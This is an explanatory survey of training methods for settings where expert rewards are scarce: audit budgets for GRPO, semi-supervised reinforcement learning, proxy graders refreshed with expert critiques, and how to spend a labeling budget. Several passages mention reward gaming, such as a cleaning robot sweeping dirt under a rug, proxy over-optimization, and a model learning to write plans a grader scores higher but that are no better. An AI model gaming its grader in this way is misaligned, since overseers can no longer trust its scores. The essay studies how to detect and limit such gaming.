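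Sakib and colleagues recommend auditing groups with more passes, which seems to contradict the argument above. But they didn't train a model. They wanted to estimate, with as little variance as possible, the rewards a full audit would assign to a fixed set of attempts at software tasks. A group with many passes may matter more to that estimate because it has more chances to contain an error. If each pass has a 10% chance of being wrong, a group with one pass has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a group with eight passes has a 57% chance. In training, a wrong pass matters more when it is the only pass in its group, because GRPO encourages it so strongly.

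The difference in goals is probably only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues chose the audit probabilities in the last row of the table to reduce variance, and on their data that also meant more audits where few answers passed. So the lowest-variance choice depends on where the errors are. Finding those probabilities took another 5,250 trusted checks, which the table doesn't include.

### If the trusted check were a specialist

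All these experiments used small models and trusted checks that required almost no resources. If each audit took a specialist half an hour, the 1,385 audits in one of the LeetCode runs would take about 690 hours. Each training step would need an average of 17 hours of auditing, and the next step can't begin until the verdicts arrive.

In LeetCode, the budget for low-pass audits could be cut to 20% of passing answers, but a 10% budget left accepted errors at 40% to 45%. Multiplying the changes in advantage by about three made a 10% budget (456 audits) work, though this was tested in only one run. Choosing groups better could also reduce the number of audits needed. In Countdown-Code, an idealized rule matched low-pass audits with 648 audits instead of 1,403. It used advance knowledge of the errors to choose groups based on the gap in advantages that CARE is designed to predict.

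The developer also has to start auditing early. With a 20% budget on the original LeetCode run, accepted errors ended below 0.3% when low-pass audits began at step 80, but at 31% when they began at step 120. A likely reason is that by step 120 errors had already spread to groups where most answers pass, which low-pass audits reach last.

A developer can partly predict whether a method will work by calculating the total advantage it would leave on accepted errors at the start of training. The sign of that total correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which Li and colleagues recorded a prediction beforehand. But they calculated it on about 1,000 prompts with known errors, and having specialists label that many prompts could cost more than the audits during training.

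Both research teams assumed that audits are always right, but even programs used as trusted checks often aren't. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Specialists make mistakes too, and low-pass audits make those mistakes more harmful because the audits focus on the groups with the strongest advantages. If a specialist wrongly rejects the only correct answer among 16, the answer's advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75. As with random spot checks, occasional random mistakes do little harm. If this one happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is still +3.0. But an error that specialists always approve keeps its full advantage of +3.75 however often they audit it, while training removes the errors they can recognize.

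## Training on outputs the expert never scores

Even well-chosen audits leave most of a model's outputs without an expert label. If specialists have judged 2,000 of 100,000 research plans, the developer can train on those 2,000 and discard the rest, or also try to learn from the other 98,000. The second option is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The learner receives the expert's reward for only a small share of its attempts, or *episodes*, but has to do well on all of them. The rewarded episodes are either chosen at random or requested by the learner because it predicts they will be the most informative. The goal is to learn almost as fast and as reliably as if every episode had a reward.

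Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) trace the idea of training on outputs the expert never scores to a 2016 essay by Christiano and a paper by Amodei and colleagues from the same year, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the work is finding easy-to-collect signals that predict the expert's reward, and learning when they stop predicting it. For a cleaning robot, the true reward might be the result of a person's thorough inspection. Someone's answer to "Is the room clean?" usually predicts that result, and checking for visible dirt is easier but less accurate. If the robot sweeps dirt under the rug, the visible-dirt check no longer predicts the inspection result, and a learner that sees enough inspections can discover this.

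### Early experiments with robots

Finn and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots. Rewards were missing from entire settings rather than from random episodes. One robot, shaped like a cheetah, received rewards for jumping over a 0.2-meter wall but not a 0.5-meter wall. The algorithm first trained the robot in the setting with rewards and saved its behavior there as examples of success. In the setting without rewards, the algorithm then alternated between two steps. It fitted a reward function that favored the saved examples over the robot's current attempts, and it trained the robot on that function.

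The robot succeeded 56% of the time across a range of wall heights when trained only with true rewards on the low wall, and 79% of the time when trained with this method. A simpler method, which trained a reward predictor on the low wall and then left it fixed, reached 73%. But on a task that involved steering around an obstacle, the fixed predictor reduced success from 65% to 29%, while the full method raised it to 79%. Unscored experience can therefore make a learner worse if the predicted rewards are wrong.

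Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) had more success with predicted rewards in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*. They used 181 to 371 successful episodes per task to train a reward model, which then scored about 8,000 recorded episodes of a simulated robot arm. On several tasks, the arm performed nearly as well as it did with true rewards, even though the reward models were imperfect. However, the set of recorded episodes was fixed, whereas a language model's outputs change as it trains.

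### Predicting the missing rewards

In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply reward prediction to language models. They gave a model true rewards for 20% of its training questions in math, coding and general question answering. For each remaining question, their method finds similar questions with known rewards, and a small neural network uses them to predict whether each new answer is correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 68.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with 70.5% when every answer had a true reward.

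That is 97% of full performance, but the comparison is flattering, because training on the scored 20% alone already gave 62.7%. A more informative measure is the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the possible improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

With the scored 20% as the baseline, the method recovered 69% of the gap. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it also reached 97% of full performance but recovered only 39% of the gap. A more conventional predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the same labels to classify answers, recovered 7% and 1%, respectively.

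A stronger model can also supply the missing rewards. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) has a judge model read each solution to an unlabeled math problem and answer "yes" or "no". The reward depends on the relative probability of the two words. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 30%, the reward is about 0.67 at the formula's standard setting. Combining these rewards with true ones on labeled problems raised scores by 5 to 10 points for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and by about 1.5 points for one with 6.7 billion. Part of the gain presumably comes from the judge's greater knowledge, and a developer training the strongest available model has no stronger judge to use.

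### Agreement among the model's own answers

Majority voting, which rewards the model's most common answer, needs neither a predictor nor a judge. A wrong majority answer can reinforce itself, as in the tests of CARE. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the model's reward can keep rising while its accuracy falls, until in extreme cases it gives the same answer to every problem.

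Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, use a small set of known answers to decide which majorities to trust:

1. For each labeled question, they record the share of solutions that are correct at each stage of training. For each unlabeled question, they record the share that agree with the majority.
2. They average the labeled records and measure how closely each unlabeled record follows that average, using cosine similarity.
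3. After a warm-up on labeled questions alone, they add the unlabeled questions with the most similar records.

If the labeled average goes from 30% to 50% to 70%, an unlabeled question that goes from 30% to 50% to 60% has a similarity of 0.997 to it. One that goes from 90% to 50% to 20% has a similarity of 0.69, and training would probably leave it out.

The table shows average scores, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model.

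| Training data | Math | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabeled, majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, majority vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, TRAPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled, TRAPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labeled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

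Adding majority votes to 1,000 labels didn't help, but selecting among the votes did. With 9% of the labels, TRAPO matched the average math score of the model trained on all the labels, although that model was better on two of the math benchmarks. Labels also had sharply diminishing returns here. Training on 4,000 labels alone closed 91% of the math gap between the starting model and the fully labeled one, so the unlabeled questions only had to close the remaining 9%.

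The selection rule can fail because a model that grows steadily more confident in a wrong answer produces the same rising record as one that is learning the right answer. In these experiments, similar records went with better performance, but the method does not guarantee this. It also requires answers that can match. Two good research plans may have almost nothing in common, so there is no obvious majority to count.

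### Filtering with a small verifier

Another approach is to train a separate model, or *verifier*, to recognize correct work, and keep only the unscored outputs that the verifier accepts with confidence. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, trained a verifier on a half-billion-parameter model's solutions to 200 math problems with known answers. The model then attempted 100,000 unlabeled problems. The verifier accepted 34,731 of the solutions, and the researchers kept the 2,911 for which its uncertainty was lowest. They fine-tuned the original model on these and the 200 labeled problems, without reinforcement learning.

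| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.2% |
| 200 labeled | 26.6% |
| 200 labeled and all 100,000 unlabeled solutions | 25.6% |
| 200 labeled and the 34,731 accepted solutions | 27.4% |
| 200 labeled and the 2,911 most confident acceptances | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labeled | 30.6% |

The verifier helped mainly by letting the researchers discard 97% of the solutions. Results were similar on questions about images, where the method scored 54.1% with 200 labels, compared with 54.5% for 2,000 labels.

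The true label count was higher than 200, because the researchers used another 500 labeled math problems to decide when to stop training. The test set had only 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. The method clearly needed fewer labels than ordinary fine-tuning, but the fifteenfold saving is a rough estimate.

Accurate filtering doesn't guarantee better performance. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) selected model-written solutions when repeated attempts agreed, and 91% to 100% of the selected answers were correct. Reusing these solutions as examples slightly improved performance on two math benchmarks and reduced it on a third.

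### Updating the proxy with written feedback

In most of these language-model experiments, a label is a known answer, and software can check the model's answer against it. A research plan has no answer key, so the developer needs a proxy reward, and training will eventually over-optimize it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 by using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that too much optimization against the proxy can lower the gold score, both in reinforcement learning and when a developer generates many outputs and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score typically rises at first, so the early part of training is worth keeping.

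Ye and Benton based a training method on that pattern. They train on a proxy reward until over-optimization begins, stop, collect written feedback from the expert on new outputs, update the proxy and start again. They tested the method on the research plans and on 1,000-word short stories by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus models again acted as the expert, and for both tasks the proxy grader began as a copy of the model being trained.

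The ceiling runs used about 100,000 expert scores each and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Longer training made the outputs all alike, so the researchers chose by hand when to stop. A recovery of 100% therefore means matching the ceiling run's score at that stopping point.

#### Changing the proxy's instructions

The cheaper version of the method leaves the proxy's parameters alone and changes only its prompt:

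1. The expert grades a sample of the model's latest outputs in writing.
2. The expert model turns ten of these critiques into a rubric for the proxy. The researchers generate 10 or 20 candidate rubrics and keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 to 960 other outputs.
3. The model trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores, and the expert then grades 100 new outputs.
4. If the expert's average score has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the process returns to the first step. Otherwise training continues.

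For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, but almost all of the improvement came before the second rubric update. For plans, it also recovered about 35%, no better than the 39% from an unrevised proxy given the expert's original grading prompt. Showing the proxy a few complete critiques instead of a rubric also mostly failed.

Most of the expert samples went toward choosing between proxies and detecting over-optimization, since checking 500 training steps takes 1,000 of them. Ye and Benton tried to predict the expert's score without these checks. If training makes each output more likely in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, then a small step of size η should change the average expert score by about

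$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{proxy}}\right]$$

This is positive whenever the proxy tends to favor the same outputs as the expert. In practice, the estimates were too optimistic and usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. One likely reason is that incoherent or overlong outputs can make quality collapse suddenly. Measuring the agreement precisely also took around 1,000 expert samples, so the calculation cannot replace checking the expert's score directly.

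#### Retraining the proxy

The more effective version fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The researchers update this proxy at fixed intervals because it resists over-optimization for longer.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised proxy | 8% | Checks only | 39% | Checks only |
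| Rubric updates | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

The smallest runs used 3,000 expert critiques initially and 1,500 more at each update. The first batch has to be large because fine-tuning the story grader on only a few critiques made it agree less with the expert than it did before fine-tuning. Even a tenfold reduction would leave around 10,000 expert critiques for the plans. A later section converts these counts into hours.

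A story grader trained only on scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, led to over-optimization within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the agreement quickly fell again. A grader trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. Specialists might therefore be able to skip scoring, though writing the critiques presumably takes most of their time.

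In a narrow test, Ye and Benton found that selected samples were no better than random ones. They compared random selection with choosing the outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and with choosing those on which proxy and expert disagreed most about the advantage. Two prompts written from the same samples differed more than the selection methods' averages did. But each method chose only a handful of examples from a pool of about 100, so selection might still help when choosing thousands of critiques for fine-tuning.

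### What the experiments leave untested about people

The expert in all of these runs was a stronger language model. Ye and Benton tested two tasks and two models, with only one or two random seeds per method. Runs with identical data varied noticeably, although they say the differences between methods were larger.

A language model can write thousands of long critiques in the same format, while specialists disagree with one another, change their minds and leave one-word comments when they are busy. A larger Claude model's reasoning may also be unusually easy for a smaller one to imitate. The experiments therefore can't show whether a proxy would learn as much from 10,000 critiques by forty different people, or how many critiques those people would be willing to write.

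The expert model, Opus, also graded the final results. If the model in training had learned to write plans that Opus scored higher but that were no better, the measured gap recovered would still have gone up. An independent panel of researchers could have checked for this by reading a few dozen plans from each run.

Some earlier work did use human feedback. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for an agent to learn most of their simulated robot and Atari tasks. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* fine-tuned an open model on about 1,000 records of written human feedback. Neither study had specialists repeatedly correct a proxy for work as difficult as a research plan.

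### When unscored outputs mislead

Training on unscored outputs does harm when the proxy makes the same mistakes as the model it is training. Suppose a model wrongly treats 20 test cases as enough to detect a small effect. A proxy that began as a copy of that model probably makes the same error, and will give full marks to every plan with this flaw. Averaging several of the proxy's grades, as Ye and Benton did, reduces random noise but doesn't correct the shared error. Majority voting has the same weakness, and Kato and colleagues' verifier may too, because it started from the same base model as the generator. Expert labels can reveal a shared mistake, but only if some of the labeled outputs contain it and the expert notices.

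Drift is a separate problem, in which a proxy that is accurate on the outputs the expert scored can still fail on those the model writes later. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization changes the model's responses, which changes the cases where the reward model has to extrapolate. Scoring outputs at random doesn't prevent this, because the scored outputs are representative only of what the model wrote at that time, and it may be writing differently 500 steps later.

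Unscored data can also come from a different subject. When Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labeled math problems with 1,000 unlabeled questions from other fields, adding majority votes lowered the math score to 35.2%, from 39.4% with the 1,000 labels alone. With TRAPO's selection, the score was 41.0%.

Ye and Benton's clearest evidence on drift comes from restarting training. They took story graders from successive rounds of fine-tuning and used each to train a new copy of the original model. Near the start of training, all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the later graders agreed better, and those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap. The first-round grader, which was trained on critiques of only the original model's stories, did not. The later graders were also trained on more critiques, so it is unclear how much of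 their advantage came from newer feedback and how much from more feedback.

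## More labels per item or more items

A developer who has bought one label for a research plan can use the next label for a different plan or for a second opinion on the same one. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 yes-or-no labels from people who are right 80% of the time. With one label per plan, the developer gets 3,000 labeled plans, and 80% of the labels are correct. With three labels per plan and a majority vote, it gets 1,000 labeled plans, and 89.6% of the votes are correct.

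To get the second figure, add up the ways a majority can be right. All three people are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. For an odd number of labels m, each right with probability q, the general formula is

$$M_m(q) = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, q^{\,j} (1-q)^{m-j}$$

| One label (3,000 items) | Majority of three (1,000 items) | Majority of five (600 items) |
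|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

The formula assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on every item. Suppose every labeler is always right on one half of the plans and right 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of three is right only 82.4% of the time. If all three labelers always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

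A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best labeler alone. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) consider three people who are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time. Their majority vote is right 91% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only the best of them.

### When repetition helps training

Sheng and colleagues added random errors to the labels of 12 standard datasets and trained decision trees on them. On the mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and 60% accurate labels, extra labels for the same examples improved the classifier more than new examples did. With 50 examples and 80% accurate labels, new examples improved it more. Repeated labeling helps most when labels are poor and the classifier has already learned most of what it could from more examples.

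The cost of obtaining an item matters too. If an item costs C_U and a label C_L, then n items with m labels each cost

$$n\,(C_U + m\,C_L)$$

On a fixed budget, tripling the labels per item cuts the number of items to a third if the items are free. If an item costs as much as three labels, the total cost per item rises only from four labels' worth to six, so the developer keeps two thirds of the items. At that price ratio, with 60% accuracy and five labels per item, majority voting beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Repeated labeling has no such advantage for research plans, because a model can write them cheaply. It would have that advantage if each item were the record of an expensive laboratory experiment.

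#### Relabeling only disputed items

A developer can buy two labels per item and add a third only when the first two disagree. If each labeler is right 80% of the time, two labelers disagree on 32% of items, so an item needs 2.32 labels on average. The 3,000 labels then cover about 1,290 plans instead of 1,000, still with 89.6% accuracy.

Sheng and colleagues found that the obvious rule for allocating extra labels, relabeling the items with the most evenly split votes, eventually did worse than relabeling all items equally. If labelers are 60% accurate, the rule keeps adding labels to an item with a 600 to 400 vote because the vote is close, even though the majority is almost certainly right. Meanwhile, it never relabels an item with three identical wrong labels.

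Sheng and colleagues instead estimated the chance that the majority is wrong, assuming before any votes that every underlying vote share is equally likely. That chance is 31% after a vote of two to one, 6% after three to none and practically zero after 600 to 400. With 60% accurate labels, using this estimate to choose which items to relabel raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 73.7% to 76.4%. Choosing the items on which an ensemble of classifiers was uncertain gave 78.8%, and combining the two scores gave 79.5%. But every item in their simulation was equally hard to label, whereas specialists may split over a plan because it is difficult to judge.

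#### Learning from single labels

A training method that can identify unreliable labelers needs fewer labels per item. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) trains a classifier on the raw labels, checks how often each worker agrees with its predictions, and then retrains it with less weight on labels from workers who often disagree. A classifier can't easily learn errors that follow no pattern, so its predictions can help identify unreliable workers even with one label per item, as long as each worker labels many items.

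For a fixed total number of labels, with r per item, their upper bound on the classifier's extra error is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1 - 2\beta_r}$$

Here β_r measures the remaining doubt about an item's true label, and it falls as r rises. The √r is the penalty for having fewer items. The bounds for one and two labels per item are about equal when workers are 82.5% accurate, and above that accuracy a single label is best.

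In experiments, one label per item worked best even at much lower label accuracy. In one simulation with ten types of image, a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only 28% of labels were correct. One label per image was still best with the new method, but an older method, which estimated workers' reliability without using the classifier's predictions, did better with five labels per image than with one. Khetan and colleagues also found that one label per image was best for photographs labeled by real crowd workers, with a budget of 35,000 labels.

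Recent results on other tasks also support labeling more items. According to *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), search models ranked results better when a fixed number of labels covered more queries. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budget settings tested. In one of its datasets, the first additional vote on an item improved predictions more than twice as much as the second.

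### Finding the better of two classifiers

Test sets often have several labels per item because developers believe measurement needs cleaner data than training. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that this is wasteful when the goal is to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. With a large enough labeling budget, a developer who picks the classifier that agrees with more of the test labels is most likely to pick the better one if each item has a single label.

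For each item, let G be 1 if only the better classifier matches the test label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if both give the same answer. The developer picks the better classifier if the sum of G over all items is positive. When the true accuracies differ by ε, the average of G is (2q − 1)ε. The table applies this to classifiers with accuracies of 82% and 80%, assuming all errors are independent. The last column is approximate.

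| Labels per item | Items | Average of G | Standard deviation of G | Chance of picking the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.0120 | 0.555 | 88% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0158 | 0.555 | 81% |
| 5 | 600 | 0.0177 | 0.555 | 77% |

Cleaner labels raise the average of G but hardly change its spread, which comes mostly from items where one classifier happens to be right and the other wrong. Going from one label per item to three raises the average by 32%, but having a third as many items raises the standard error by 73%.

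A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality extends this to any label accuracy. It says that the chance of picking the wrong classifier from n items is at most

$$e^{-n\,\mathbb{E}[G]^2/2}$$

Three labels would give a smaller limit than one only if they raised the average of G by a factor of more than √3, about 1.73. The actual factor is 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. This doesn't prove the theorem, because a method with a smaller limit can still make more mistakes. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of error shrinks as the test set grows. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including very small test sets, and found no exceptions beyond apparent rounding errors.

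The theorem would apply to a developer choosing between two reward models by how often they predict specialists' preferences. It requires that labels are right more often than not, that unlabeled items are cheap, and that labeling errors don't favor the worse model. The last condition could fail if one reward model had learned the labelers' mistakes. Labeling each item more than once can then help, but only with mistakes the labelers don't share.

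### Goals that need repeated labels

Dorner and Hardt's proof does not cover measuring a classifier's exact accuracy. A classifier that is right 80% of the time will match independent labels of 80% accuracy only 68% of the time, and the majority vote of three such labels 74% of the time. When two classifiers are compared, label errors lower both scores but don't change which one ranks higher. The proof also excludes tasks with more than two possible answers and schemes that buy a third label only when the first two disagree.

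Repeated labels are also useful when the developer wants to measure disagreement itself, as when people differ about whether a reply is offensive. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated two models, one that answered like the human raters and one with some of its answers scrambled. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the models apart reliably.

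| Dataset | What they compared | Ratings needed | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations rated for safety | Most common answer | 5,000 | 40 |
| Chatbot conversations rated for safety | Full spread of answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Comments rated for toxicity | Most common answer | 2,500 | 1 |
| Comments rated for toxicity | Full spread of answers | 1,000 | 20 |

The first row seems to contradict Dorner and Hardt because each simulated model here also gives many answers per item, so more ratings per item measure both the model and the people more precisely. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the cheapest reliable design almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

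When a developer has to decide about one particular output, labeling more items also can't replace a second opinion on that output. For example, if a plan would run code on live systems, labeling a different plan doesn't make the first one any safer to approve.

### Cheap labels or accurate ones

A developer can pay more for one better label instead of asking several people. In their 2024 experiment, Mallen and Belrose used accurate labels at $1 each and weak labels from a small model at 10 cents each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the weak labels, then on the accurate ones. The table shows the best results at each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks.

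| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

At the smallest budgets, quantity matters most, because the developer can't afford enough labels, weak or accurate, to teach the task fully. At medium budgets, the model has learned what it can from weak labels, and the remaining money is better spent on accurate ones. At the largest budgets, the developer can afford enough accurate labels to do without weak ones.

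Putting two solved examples in each prompt during training improved performance by up to five percentage points at no extra labeling cost, probably by helping the model use what it had already learned about the task. Whether the labels on those examples were accurate made little difference.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The dollar thresholds depend on the model, and larger models needed fewer labels even then. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, reached 92% on a test of general knowledge with just ten accurate labels, so weak labels could not improve the result. The tasks also drew on knowledge the models already had, whereas judging a new research plan may not.

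### Human and synthetic data at the same cost

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference data with data produced entirely by models. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two candidate responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model chose the better one. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then on the preferences themselves. They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both kinds of data, and also $13,000 for human data.

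| Task | Human pair | Synthetic pair | Pairs for $1,000 | Did human data catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 769 human or 98,000 synthetic | At $13,000, for two of three models |
| Summarization | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 769 human or 51,500 synthetic | No |

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, and spending more had little effect or made models worse. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. At the budgets tested for both kinds of data, human data had little effect and sometimes made models worse. On summarization, a Qwen model won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on $300 of human data, and 53% after training on $15,600 of it.

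In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, mixing human and synthetic data nearly always did worse than using the better source alone. With a $13,000 budget, they spent 95% to 99% on human data, because spending 90% would still have left 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. For Llama on summarization, mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Mallen and Belrose did benefit from a mixture, but they used the weak labels first and the accurate ones afterward, so the order may matter.

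The human data came from crowd workers, other paid annotators and public Reddit posts, so it doesn't represent expert judgment. The $1.30 is an estimate based on what another project paid crowd workers. Quality varied widely between sources, and training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse. If a specialist earned $100 an hour and took half an hour per judgment, $13,000 would buy only 260 labels, and we can't tell from this experiment how useful those labels would be.

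A model also judged the results. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but the two researchers checked only 50 comparisons per task and agreed on just 60% of the summaries. The synthetic helpfulness data imitated the format of the dataset that supplied the test questions, which may have given the synthetic data an advantage.

Even for the synthetic data, the judging model voted 32 times on each pair, and judging accounted for almost 99% of the cost. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, so a few votes would usually have given the same answer. A single vote per pair would have cut the total cost to roughly a twentieth.

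### Dividing the budget between stages of training

The budget may also have to cover different kinds of data. *Demonstrations* are answers for a model to imitate, and models usually train on them before reinforcement learning or training on preferences. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide up to 15,000 labeled examples between the two stages, on four tasks and with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

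Many different splits scored close to the best. On most tasks, the splits that achieved at least 90% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This share was generally wider when a demonstration cost up to ten times as much as a preference pair. But the 90% threshold is loose, since if the best split scored 80%, one that scored 72% would still count as close to the best.

To choose a split, Wang and colleagues recommend training the smallest model in a family once at each of five splits, spending 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget on demonstrations. The developer then takes the midpoint of the splits that scored within 5% or 10% of the best. When they applied this method to larger models of up to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split scored within 5% of the best in 94% of cases and within 10% in 97%.

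The procedure saves computing but not labels. Testing both extremes at the full budget requires a full budget of demonstrations and another of preference data, which is twice as many examples as the final run will use. A developer who has to buy every example from specialists would do better to test the splits on existing or synthetic data, or start near the middle.

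## Combining many cheap, noisy labels

*Weak supervision* trains a model on many cheap signals instead of expert labels. Each source, such as a crowd worker, a language model or a simple rule, votes on an output or *abstains*. For research plans, a program might vote "bad" if a plan never mentions a control condition and abstain otherwise. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each source is, without using any correct labels, and combines the votes into a probability that each plan is good.

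### Weights instead of equal votes

Suppose that source i is right with probability p_i on every plan, that the sources make their mistakes independently, and that good and bad plans are equally common. Bayes' rule then multiplies the evidence from the votes, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i v_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

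Here v_i is +1 for a "good" vote, −1 for a "bad" vote and 0 for an abstention. The weight w_i is the log-odds that the source is right. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other voting rule does better under these assumptions, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013).

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one at 70% gets 0.85 and one at 60% gets 0.41, so the most accurate source outvotes the other two combined. A source that guesses at random gets zero. One that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its votes count toward the opposite label.

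### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The developer doesn't know the accuracies beforehand. With the right answers it could calculate them, and with the accuracies it could estimate the answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed alternating between the two. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze the simplest version, in which each source has a single accuracy:

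1. Start with provisional labels, such as majority votes.
2. Estimate each source's accuracy as its average agreement with the current labels (the M-step).
3. Use those accuracies as weights to recalculate the probability that each plan is good (the E-step).
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

If X_ij is 1 when source i calls plan j good and 0 when it calls it bad, and y_j is the current probability that plan j is good, the two steps for m plans are

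$$p_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left[ X_{ij}\, y_j + (1 - X_{ij})(1 - y_j) \right], \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i v_{ij} w_i}}$$

For example, sources A, B and C are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, and each votes on 100 plans. The table uses the vote counts that these accuracies would produce on average.

| Votes | Plans | Chance the majority is right, after one round | After the estimates settle |
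|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 39 | 98% | 97% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 15 | 67% | 28% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 19 | 78% | 85% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 27 | 90% | 93% |

A agrees with the majority on 85 plans, B on 81 and C on 73, so the first M-step estimates their accuracies as 85%, 81% and 73%. The corresponding weights are 1.73, 1.45 and 0.99. When A disagrees with the others, B and C have a total weight of 2.44, which is 0.71 more than A's, so the majority has a 67% chance of being right.

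The next M-step gives A partial credit for those 15 plans and lowers the estimates to 82%, 77% and 66%, with C's falling the most. By about the sixth round, A's vote has more weight than B's and C's combined, and the estimates later settle at the true 90%, 70% and 60%. The weighted vote then always follows A and is right on 90% of plans, compared with 83% for majority voting. In a real sample of 100 plans, the counts would vary by chance and the estimates would be much rougher.

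The same votes fit a second solution equally well, in which the accuracies are 10%, 30% and 40% and every label is reversed. Gao and Zhou choose between the two by assuming that the sources are right more than half the time on average.

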